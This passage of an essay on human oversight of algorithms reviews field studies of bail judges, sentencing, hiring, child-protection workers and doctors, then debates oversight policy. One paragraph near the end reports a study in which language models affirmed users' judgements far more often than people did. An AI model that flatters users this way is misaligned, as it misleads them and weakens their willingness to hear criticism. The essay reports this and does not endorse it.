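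A 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues had more optimistic results. People who consulted a chatbot did better than the chatbot alone or people without it. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that on factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the chatbot were less likely to be right. This suggests that many participants answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted what the chatbot told them. That strategy is sensible, but it depends on people knowing things the AI doesn't, so its benefit shrinks as AI systems learn more general knowledge. It should stay useful for longer where people have information that the AI never receives, such as the note about the courier's parental leave.

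## What happened in courts, hiring, welfare offices and hospitals

When a judge jails a defendant before trial, no one learns whether that person would have stayed out of trouble if released. Researchers therefore can't easily tell whether the judge was right to override an algorithm that recommended release. They have found ways to work around this, and their studies of real decisions cover trained people with real cases, ordinary workloads and something to lose, which most experiments leave out.

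### Outcomes that nobody sees

Researchers call this the *selective labels problem*. Suppose a judge sees 100 defendants and releases 80, of whom 12 (15%) miss a court date or are arrested again. An algorithm would also have released 80, but only 70 of the same people, and 9 of those 70 got into trouble. The judge jailed the other ten, so the court has no record of how they would have behaved if released. The algorithm's failure rate could be anywhere from 9 in 80 (11%), if all ten would have behaved well, to 19 in 80 (24%), if all ten would have got into trouble. The judge's overrides did harm in the first case and a lot of good in the second.

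The overseer may also care about something the score doesn't measure. A judge who spares a 19-year-old with a high risk score may have misjudged the risk, or may think prison is the wrong punishment for someone so young. Counting every later arrest as the judge's mistake assumes that the judge misjudged the risk.

Judges also set different thresholds for release, so a fair comparison of their skill has to hold the number of releases constant.

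### Bail judges who overrode a risk score

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic US city between 2016 and 2020. For each defendant, the judge received a report with two risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, or 18% overall. The law let judges consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or be arrested for a new crime, which removes much of the doubt about their aims.

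The court assigned judges to cases roughly at random within each shift, so the judges saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score, and how those defendants behaved suggests how those jailed by other judges would have behaved if released. Angelova and colleagues extrapolated from this pattern to estimate how many defendants would get into trouble if every judge released everyone below that score. They could then compare each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate.

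On average, misconduct among people released was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges' decisions than it would have been under the algorithm. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, while the remaining 10% did better in both accuracy and fairness. Nearly 70% of judges chose their overrides no better than chance.

The better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement, but they were no more experienced than the others and had similar politics and demographics. Both groups overrode the algorithm about as often, and for defendants who looked similar on the facts it used. The difference seems to lie in how they used the rest of the report, which could mention mental illness, homelessness or a threat to a witness. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to the aggravating factors that court staff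 had noted. They also jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing the case of another defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

When Angelova and colleagues surveyed the judges, the weaker ones attached far more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better ones cared more about mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, calls the evidence on how the better judges use information suggestive, because there were only 62 judges in all.

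The main weakness is that the missing outcomes are still estimates. Several ways of calculating them gave similar results, but if Angelova and colleagues had ignored the random assignment and assumed the best or the worst about everyone in jail, the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could have been anything from 0% to 98%. The estimates for individual judges are also too imprecise to identify the good ones reliably, so the city couldn't reserve overrides for its best tenth. These judges usually made up their minds from the report before the hearing, which rarely lasted five minutes, so an overseer who talks to the person might learn more.

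### Sentencing in Virginia

According to *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026), Kleinberg and colleagues simulated in 2017 what would happen if a machine learning algorithm decided which defendants to jail before trial. They estimated that crime by defendants awaiting trial could fall by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or that jailing could fall by up to 41.9% without more crime.

In the early 2000s, Virginia began giving judges risk scores for people convicted of nonviolent felonies. The state hoped to keep low-risk offenders out of prison but left the final decision to judges. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared offenders just below the cutoff for a lenient recommendation with otherwise similar offenders just above it. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about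 23% shorter. The scores therefore influenced judges, although fewer than half of the people recommended for an alternative to prison got one.

Stevenson and Doleac tested whether using the scores reduced crime by comparing offenders who were eligible for a score with those who weren't, before and after the scores were introduced. They found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges had shifted prison time from people with low scores to people with high scores, and the overall rate of imprisonment for nonviolent offenders didn't change.

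Age is part of the explanation. Young people reoffend more, so the algorithm gave them higher scores, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy. The scores raised young defendants' chance of imprisonment by 4 percentage points relative to older ones. If judges had followed every recommendation, the increase would have been 15 points. A researcher who counted only reoffending would record many of these overrides as errors, though the judges may have known the risk and decided that something else mattered more. Stevenson and Doleac's 2024 published version concludes that following the algorithm strictly would have reduced imprisonment overall but lengthened sentences for the young. Whether the overrides did good depends on how one weighs those two results.

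Racial gaps in sentencing grew in the courts where risk scores had the most influence, partly because judges were more lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards black defendants with the same scores. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) describes a similar pattern in Kentucky, where judges overrode lenient bail recommendations more often for black defendants than for similar white defendants.

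The Virginia study compares groups over time, so its results may reflect some other change that affected only one group. Reoffending is also very hard to predict. Even under ideal conditions, Stevenson and Doleac's own model explained less than 3% of the variation in it.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

Dane County, Wisconsin, ran a randomised trial of how risk scores affect judges' decisions in real criminal cases. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an early analysis by Imai and colleagues, describes it as probably the first of its kind. The trial randomised whether the judge at a person's first hearing saw the Public Safety Assessment, a score based on age and criminal history, together with a recommendation. The judge then either released the person on a signature or demanded cash bail.

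*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) shows how such a trial can compare judges' mistakes with and without the score, despite the unseen outcomes. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, and the judge releases 600 on a signature who then stay out of trouble without the score, and 610 with it. Because the groups were formed at random, each should contain about the same number of people who would behave if released. With the score, about ten fewer people must therefore have faced an unnecessary demand for cash. The other kind of error, releasing someone who then commits a crime, can be counted directly in both groups. Adding the changes in the two kinds of error shows whether the judge made more or fewer mistakes with the score, even though the total number of mistakes remains unknown.

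Across 1,891 cases, the score made no significant difference to the judge's accuracy. The judge's decision differed from the algorithm's recommendation in 30% of cases when the recommendation was hidden and in about 25% when it was visible. In most of these disagreements, the algorithm recommended cash bail and the judge didn't impose it.

The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate a range for how well it would have done. Even so, the algorithm would clearly have demanded cash more often than the judge did from people who didn't need to pay it. The judge's own decisions were better than the algorithm's if an unnecessary demand for cash is at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who is arrested again. Below that ratio, the data don't show whose decisions were better. Ben-Michael and colleagues also tried Llama 3,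 a general-purpose language model, on the same facts, and it too was harsher than the judge. That comparison is dated because much better models now exist.

This is nearly the opposite of Angelova's result, and the quality of the algorithm may explain much of the difference. The Wisconsin analysis covers only about 40% of the cases in the trial. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) covers all of them, and found that people with high scores missed court only a little more often than people with low scores. A judge could match a score that weak without being very accurate.

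In the full trial, the recommendations also changed decisions without significantly changing later outcomes. Among people with the second-highest score for new crime, 45% got a signature release when the recommendation was available and 58% when it wasn't. But 28% of people in the group with recommendations were arrested for a new crime, compared with 27% in the other group, a difference probably due to chance. Missed court dates, days in jail and racial gaps didn't change significantly either.

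Griffin and colleagues suspect that bail itself has very little effect. They estimate that the judge's choice would change the behaviour of only about 5% of the people arrested. If that is right, even a perfect algorithm with a perfect overseer could hardly have reduced crime in Dane County, and the trial is weaker evidence about the quality of oversight than it first seems.

### Managers who overruled a job test

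The best-known study of overrides in hiring, *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018), examined 15 firms that hired people for low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms adopted an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red. Managers saw the ratings and were encouraged to use them, but could still hire whomever they preferred.

The test was useful. Half the workers in these jobs leave within about 99 days, and firms spend several weeks of that time training them. In an early draft, Hoffman and colleagues estimated that workers hired after firms introduced the test stayed about 15% longer.

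Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired, or a red applicant while a yellow or green one went unhired. Their data cover about 91,000 hires by 445 managers after the test was introduced. Managers who made more exceptions ended up with workers who left sooner, even when the applicants had similar test scores. They should have ended up with better workers if they made exceptions because they had noticed something in an interview that the test had missed. Exceptions also brought no gain in productivity in the firms that recorded output per hour, so managers do not seem to have been accepting shorter stays in return for more productive workers.

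The firms didn't record job offers, which is the study's biggest weakness. If every green applicant turned down an offer and the manager then hired a yellow one, the manager would appear to have overruled the test. Managers may also have made exceptions when the green applicants were unusually weak. Hoffman and colleagues tried to allow for both possibilities but couldn't observe either directly.

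Also, the study compared managers who made many exceptions with managers who made few, so it is good evidence that these managers overruled the test too often, but it doesn't show that every exception was a mistake. A manager who made two exceptions a year, for reasons she could explain, might still have improved on the test. How long someone stays matters greatly to the firm, but it doesn't show whether the test or the manager treated applicants fairly.

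### Child-protection workers who saw past a faulty score

The most encouraging field evidence for human oversight comes from a software fault in a tool used by the child abuse and neglect hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The hotline's call workers decide which reports to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them the tool, which scores each report from 1 to 20 based on the family's history with public services. If the predicted risk that a child would be taken into care was high enough, the tool marked the investigation as mandatory, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

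The county later discovered that some of the tool's inputs had been wrong, often because a database query returned zero when it shouldn't have, so some families had received the wrong score. No researcher could ethically have introduced these errors on purpose. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and checked what the workers had done.

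The workers investigated about 45% of reports both before and after they got the tool, but they chose different ones, so they had not simply ignored it. Among reports that a correct score would have marked as mandatory, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

The workers also did not follow the wrong scores blindly. Among reports that displayed a score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the others. When a correct score would have made the investigation mandatory, they investigated at about the same rate however low the displayed score was. Visits to the families suggest that the workers were right, because social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the rest.

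They were worse at catching scores that were too high. When the tool wrongly marked a report as mandatory, they still investigated 57% of the time, compared with 66% for all the reports it marked as mandatory. In the middle of the scale, scores that were too high had little visible effect on their decisions.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for the workers' success. The workers heard the call themselves, and they had the access and time to check the same records the tool used, where the information was correct. They had also learned the job without a score, so they knew how to read a file. The tool gave no explanation and did not list its inputs. A list might have exposed the fault, or it might have tempted workers to read it instead of the records.

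This is strong evidence that people can limit the damage when a system malfunctions. Comparisons of average accuracy can miss this benefit, because a tool that works well for two years and then fails for a month may still have an excellent average. The study is weaker evidence that workers improve on a tool that works, because it treats the corrected score as the standard. A corrected score isn't always the right answer, and many of the errors were small. Social workers also visited only the families that call workers had chosen to investigate, so what they would have found in the others is unknown. Workers who joined after 2016 may not be as good at reading a file without help.

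*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) reports a finding by Cheng and colleagues that the same tool's decisions would have been racially biased on their own, and that workers reduced the bias by overriding mistaken decisions. De-Arteaga and colleagues had earlier compared decisions before and after the tool arrived and found only small changes, with slightly fewer investigations of black children and slightly more of white children. The two results are compatible, because workers could have kept racial gaps roughly where they were while preventing the tool from widening them.

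*Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection by Grimon and Mills, found that giving workers access to an algorithmic tool narrowed the racial gap in investigations of low-risk children.

### Doctors, guidelines and AI

Doctors were overriding written guidelines long before they were overriding AI. Angelova and colleagues summarise two studies of this. Abaluck and colleagues (2021) found that most departures from the guidelines for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, were not justified by how much the particular patients stood to benefit, and that many doctors' choices were no better than random. Finkelstein and colleagues (2022) found that doctors and their close relatives follow guidelines on medication less often than other patients do. This may mean that doctors know when a guideline doesn't fit, at least for patients they know well.

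Among AI studies, the radiology experiment by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz most closely resembles the bail studies, because the radiologists had the AI's prediction and made the final judgement. According to Angelova and colleagues, the predictions made radiologists more likely to be right on average only when they also had contextual information about the patient.

### Why some overrides helped and others hurt

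The workers and judges who overrode well had relevant information that the algorithm lacked. The Allegheny workers had the call and the correct records. The best bail judges noticed mental illness or an inability to pay. But the other bail judges read the same kind of reports, and the hiring managers also had information the test lacked, from interviews. Extra information helps only if it predicts the outcome and the overseer gives it the right weight. Knowing about the courier's parental leave would help because it explains the fact that lowered her score, but an officer's impression that she was disorganised on the phone probably wouldn't.

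Feedback may explain why some people learn to weigh such information and others don't. Bail judges, like loan officers, can see only one of their two kinds of mistake. The recruiters in Hoffman's study probably didn't supervise the people they hired, so they may not have known who left after a month. In Allegheny, a social worker visited the family whenever workers chose to investigate a report, so those decisions could at least be checked. But none of these studies varied or measured feedback, so its role is a plausible guess.

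The evidence on incentives is more direct. Judges in Virginia told Stevenson and Doleac that they face worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for locking up someone who wouldn't have. The economist Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in only some cases, and found that lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. This fits the idea that judges fear blame less when they can point to the algorithm. If so, a recommendation may change a decision even when the judge learns nothing new about the defendant from it.

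Public pressure can also lead judges to override algorithms less often. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) examined bail judges facing competitive elections. Just before the vote, judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, and shortly afterwards they returned to their previous behaviour. Defendant misconduct barely changed, so overriding less hardly improved the judges' decisions.

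## Should human oversight be required?

The usual argument for requiring human oversight by law has three premises:

1. AI systems make errors that do serious harm.
2. An overseer can catch enough of these errors to outweigh the correct decisions they spoil.
3. No cheaper safeguard does as well.

Even if all three are true, they show only that oversight is worth having. The case for requiring it also assumes that organisations won't pay for enough of it themselves. That is plausible in lending, because a mistaken refusal hardly affects the bank but leaves the courier without her van.

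Few people dispute the first premise. Experiments and field studies show that whether the second holds varies widely between overseers and tasks, so a law covering every high-risk system can't take it for granted. In a legal article also called *Better Together?* (2025), Ana Maria Corrêa, Sara Garsia and Abdullah Elbi accept that overseers may rely too much on the AI or lack time and knowledge, but think the extra safeguard still seems preferable, at least to a regulator. But human review sometimes makes decisions worse, so adding it isn't necessarily preferable.

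Researchers have rarely tested the third premise. In one exception, Anthropic compared an automated check with human testers, and the check blocked far more of the dangerous commands than the testers did. A bank has other cheap options, such as comparing refusal rates across thousands of files, correcting the model, or asking every applicant with a gap in income to explain it.

### Green's case against

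Ben Green, who ran the risk-score experiments with Chen, makes the best-known case against these requirements in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021). He examined 41 laws, guidance documents, court rulings and manuals from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 stress that officials must keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

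Green's first objection is that people can't reliably do what these policies require. Restricting fully automated decisions doesn't affect most tools in courts and child protection, where a person already makes the final decision. Elsewhere, an agency can avoid the restriction by having an employee click "confirm". Policies that rely on discretion need people to override algorithms wisely, and Green finds that people usually don't.

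The documents that call for meaningful involvement don't define it, but they suggest that overseers should be free to disagree with the system, should understand it and should weigh all the relevant information. Judges are already free to disagree with algorithms, and many do so badly. Explanations of a system's outputs can make people trust wrong outputs more. Weighing all the information is hard because an algorithm changes what people pay attention to. In simulated cases, judges, law students and members of the public gave a defendant's risk more weight relative to other considerations when they saw a risk score.

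Later evidence mostly supports this objection, but the word "reliably" is needed because there are exceptions. About a tenth of the bail judges in Angelova's study did better than the algorithm, and child-protection workers in Allegheny County limited the damage from faulty scores. Green mentions the Allegheny result but gives it little weight.

The second objection is that these policies make flawed systems look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a commercial risk score, when sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory, because courts have no reason to use the score unless it improves sentences, which it can't do without changing some of them.

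Oversight policies can also shift blame from the people who chose a system to those who operate it, making the operators a "moral crumple zone". After Detroit police wrongly arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the technology and the police chief blamed the investigators, though the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators had been careless, but they had not chosen to buy the system.

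These cases show how officials and companies use oversight to defend a system. *Loomis* is the strongest example, because the court made human discretion a condition of using the score. The cases don't show how often oversight leads an agency to adopt a bad system it would otherwise have rejected.

Green adds that even perfect overseers would leave some objections unanswered. People who oppose police facial recognition because it expands surveillance would still object to a version that never made mistakes. Good oversight could even make such a system harder to oppose.

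### Making the agency prove its case

Green wants to replace these policies with what he calls *institutional oversight*. Before an agency adopts an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, it would have to show in writing that the algorithm is suitable and that the proposed human oversight works. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan.

Some uses would be banned. For the rest, whether to require human oversight depends on how much judgement about individual circumstances the decision needs, and on whether the algorithm is trustworthy, meaning it has passed open and rigorous tests suited to the stakes.

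| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | People decide, with the algorithm's help only where research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm decides most or all cases | People decide, with the algorithm's help only where research shows a benefit |

Suppose a welfare agency wants software that flags possible overpayments for staff to check. Under Green's plan, members of the public would first try the task in a laboratory, an inexpensive way to find problems. The agency's own staff would then do the same. If the software improved their decisions and they could oversee it properly, the agency could seek approval, and it would keep tracking overrides after launch. Green's model for approval is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, under which city departments must report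 publicly on surveillance technology and get the City Council's consent before using it.

This plan tests the second premise instead of assuming it. Its weakness is that an agency must show that people decide better with the algorithm than without it, but nobody has to show that people decide well without it. Where officials decide badly on their own, a demanding standard of proof lets their mistakes continue. The proof may also be impossible to get, since no one can observe how a jailed defendant would have behaved on release. Green replies that an agency that rejects an algorithm can still reform its decisions in other ways.

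### Building in distrust

Institutions, like individuals, can fail at oversight. An agency may design its tests to get the answer it wants, and a council may approve a report that none of its members understand. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, warns that an auditor who hopes a technology company will hire them again has a reason to be lenient.

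Laux agrees with Green that agencies should test their overseers, but doubts that tests can settle everything. Although most people accept fewer deaths and injuries as a measure of safety, measuring whether overseers protect people's rights requires agreement on what a fair result is. A report full of figures may hide the lack of such agreement.

Laux's own proposal draws on the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that citizens can trust a democracy because its rules are designed on the assumption that officials may be incompetent or corrupt. Elections, courts and the separation of powers limit the damage such officials can do. Laux derives six principles for overseers from this idea. The table applies them to the welfare agency and lists the difficulties Laux acknowledges.

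| Principle | What the agency might do | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | Test its overseers and explain why it uses them | People may disagree about what counts as a good result |
| Periodical mandates | Change its outside auditor every few years | A new auditor has less experience of the system |
| Collective decisions | Have several people review a case | Groups can amplify their members' mistakes |
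| Limited institutional powers | Let a second body check the auditor | The second body needs comparable technical skill |
| Justiciability and accountability | Let claimants complain, appeal or sue | They need to know how the oversight failed |
| Transparency | Publish how well its overseers perform | Ordinary people have to be able to understand the figures |

The AI Act's rule that two people must confirm a biometric match may be meant to guard against bad motives. If the aim is better judgement, Laux thinks two people are almost always too few. If each reviewer wrongly confirms 20% of false matches and wrongly rejects 10% of true ones, and their mistakes are unrelated, two reviewers who must both confirm a match will let through 4% of false matches and reject 19% of true ones. Three reviewers who decide by majority will let through about 10% of false matches and reject about 3% of true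 ones. Two are therefore better if the main danger is a wrongful arrest, but three make fewer mistakes overall when false and true matches are equally common.

Laux draws the principles from democratic theory and hasn't tested them on overseers. The principles seem better suited to correcting bad incentives than a lack of skill, as Laux also expects. For Laux, oversight is meant to keep technology under human control and distrust is a way to prevent the worst failures, so the proposal isn't an argument for removing people.

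### Reasons that don't depend on accuracy

Some people would want a human overseer even if human review didn't make decisions more accurate, partly for the sake of dignity. A loan file describes only part of a person, and being judged by software can feel dehumanising. Green cites the computer scientist Reuben Binns, who argues that justice to an individual requires human judgement when a decision involves ethics and context. But Green also cites the legal scholar Aziz Huq to support the view that a general right to a human decision may be unwise.

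*Better Together?* gives the example of a teacher who talks to a failing student, learns that he is looking after his siblings, and extends his deadlines. Part of the benefit is accuracy, because the teacher discovers a fact that the marks didn't show. An AI system that asked the right question could discover it too. The rest of the benefit is that the student has another person who understands his situation.

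A separate reason to require human oversight is to let people be heard. The courier may want to put her case to someone who can change the decision, whether or not she wins. Oversight also matters for democratic authority, because when the state jails people or stops their benefits, citizens should be able to hold someone to account for the rules it applies and vote that person out.

These arguments are harder to defend when human review makes decisions worse. For example, a judge might override a recommendation to release a black defendant but follow it for a white defendant with the same score. If the judge jails the black defendant out of prejudice, a human has made the decision, but that does nothing for the defendant's dignity. The argument from dignity therefore supports careful and unprejudiced attention, which a human overseer may not give.

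The argument that applicants should be heard is stronger, although it doesn't justify reviewing every case. When the system is wrong 2% of the time, the loan officer who catches half of its errors and spoils 3% of its correct outputs gets about 19 fewer decisions right per 1,000 than the system would alone, and he doesn't speak to any applicants. Suppose he instead hears only the 50 applicants who ask to speak to him, and catches errors and spoils correct outputs at the same rates. If the system were wrong in 2% of these cases too, he would get about one fewer decision right than the system. If it were wrong in three or more of the 50, he would probably improve the results. That seems realistic, because people with a good reason to complain are more likely to ask.

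Green objects that a right to human review on request puts the burden on people who have already been harmed. Many don't know about the right or can't wait for a review. A bank could reduce this problem by inviting every applicant to respond before a refusal becomes final.

Democratic authority mainly concerns who makes the rules. A parliament could decide that software may issue parking fines, and the fines would have democratic backing even if no official reviewed each one. An official who overrides the software for private reasons might weaken that authority. The argument therefore supports public control over which systems the state uses and what their goals are, much like the second stage of Green's plan. *Better Together?* similarly calls human involvement in AI decisions "a normative and political choice", which societies might keep making even if machines could do all the checking.

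Technology executives argued about the same choice in November 2026. Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI. Meta's Alexandr Wang and OpenAI's Sam Altman spoke against this. Mills also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that people will want AI to make life-critical decisions but will want to make many others themselves, even if they decide worse. Castro (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he wants to surrender human free will, and that he distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task such as driving a car. Castro also reported that Axios stood by its story.

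### What decision subjects think is fair

People might find a process fairer if a human overseer gives them dignity and a hearing. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, using a system Amsterdam had planned for finding illegal holiday rentals.

They first interviewed 21 people who rented out their homes. Most welcomed AI as a way to screen reports but wanted a civil servant involved. Six thought that an AI system couldn't take account of their circumstances or let them argue their case. One said that a civil servant would give an owner "a chance to at least defend and argue", even though some owners might lie.

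In the experiment that followed, 223 people read about a city that used AI to investigate a reported home. In some versions the AI sent the owner a warning by itself, and in others a civil servant looked at the AI's result and decided whether to send the warning. The versions also differed in whether the AI followed fixed rules or calculated a probability, and in whether it used public records or camera footage.

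Participants thought the civil servant and AI together were more able, more benevolent and more principled than the AI alone. They also rated the process as fairer, by about 1.25 points on a seven-point scale. The other two features did not, by themselves, clearly change how principled the decision-maker seemed.

Benevolence ratings were negative both with the civil servant (−0.5) and without (−1.7), on a scale from −3 to 3. Yurrita and colleagues suggest that people may resent having no alternative to a public authority, or may have found the warning too harsh. Once the analysis accounted for ability and principles, benevolence didn't significantly predict fairness. This counts against the argument from empathy, since participants seemed to care more about whether the decision-maker was competent and principled than whether it was kind.

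The kind of intervention may matter too. In two earlier studies, a human only supervised the AI, either for every decision or when its confidence was low, and people judged the process no fairer than full automation. Yurrita and colleagues think their result may differ from these because the civil servant made the decision. That is plausible, but nobody compared the two roles in the same experiment, and the studies also measured people's views differently.

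Participants judged a description of a process that hadn't affected them, and they had no evidence about whether the civil servant caught any mistakes. An organisation could therefore make its decisions seem fairer by adding an overseer who achieves nothing. Laux cites an experiment by Aoki in which people initially trusted AI more when they learned that a human was in the loop, and warns that this trust can harm them if the oversight doesn't work.

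### Humanwashing

In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) name this practice after greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how environmentally friendly they are. Humanwashing means using phrases such as "human in the loop" to show a system in the best light without disclosing its possible faults.

They also object to the word "loop". In a remotely controlled robot, sensors send information to a controller, which sends instructions back to the motors, and a person can join this circuit. A decision system gathers information from many places and produces a result that doesn't usually return to them, so there is normally no such circuit. People who correct a model during training do form a loop with it, but training isn't designed to provide oversight.

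A bank comes close to having a loop when it retrains its system on repayment records, but refused applicants leave none.

Changing the word would achieve little if organisations kept making the same empty claims. It is more useful to ask, as Wilson and colleagues want people to, whether the person acts during training or when the system makes decisions, what effect they are supposed to have, and whether there is evidence of it. If the person has no evident effect on decisions, Wilson and colleagues consider the claim likely to be humanwashing. That may be unfair to a bank that has never measured its officers' good work, but such a bank has no grounds for advertising their oversight as a safeguard.

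Wilson and colleagues also observe that people rarely describe decision subjects as being in the loop. Ji develops this criticism, arguing that research on oversight concentrates on the professional who uses the AI and neglects the person whose life the decision affects. Ji also thinks it matters whether that person has a chance to understand, question and reshape the decision. Most proposals for helping the loan officer, such as better explanations or more time, leave the courier waiting for a letter. She knows why her income fell, and a message asking her about those four months might help more than any improvement to the loan officer's screen.

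### The people around the system

In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Isabella Banks (2026) argues that the quality of oversight depends on relationships between people as well as on how one person uses a machine. She names three such relationships: among the professionals who use a system, between those professionals and its developers, and between the professionals and the people they decide about. She builds on research by Pakarinen and Huising, who found that expertise in fields such as radiology, policing and law develops through interactions between people.

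On this view, an AI system can weaken oversight even when it makes no mistakes. An officer unsure about a file might once have asked a colleague, but a precise score can make asking seem unnecessary. Chatbots may add to the problem by being too agreeable. Banks cites a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgements 49% more often than people did, and users preferred the models that affirmed them. Someone used to this agreement may become less willing to hear a colleague's criticism.

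Officers and developers also need each other, because officers see the cases that go wrong and developers can change the system. If nobody from the software company visits the bank, the developers may not learn that officers record important facts in notes the system can't use.

The essay proposes a theory but does not test it, and its predictions about isolated professionals could be wrong. Close relationships can also spread mistakes, since colleagues who talk all day may come to share prejudices. Still, the theory fits some of the better field evidence. Unlike the loan officer, who has never spoken to the courier, the child-protection workers who were not misled by faulty scores had spoken to the callers.
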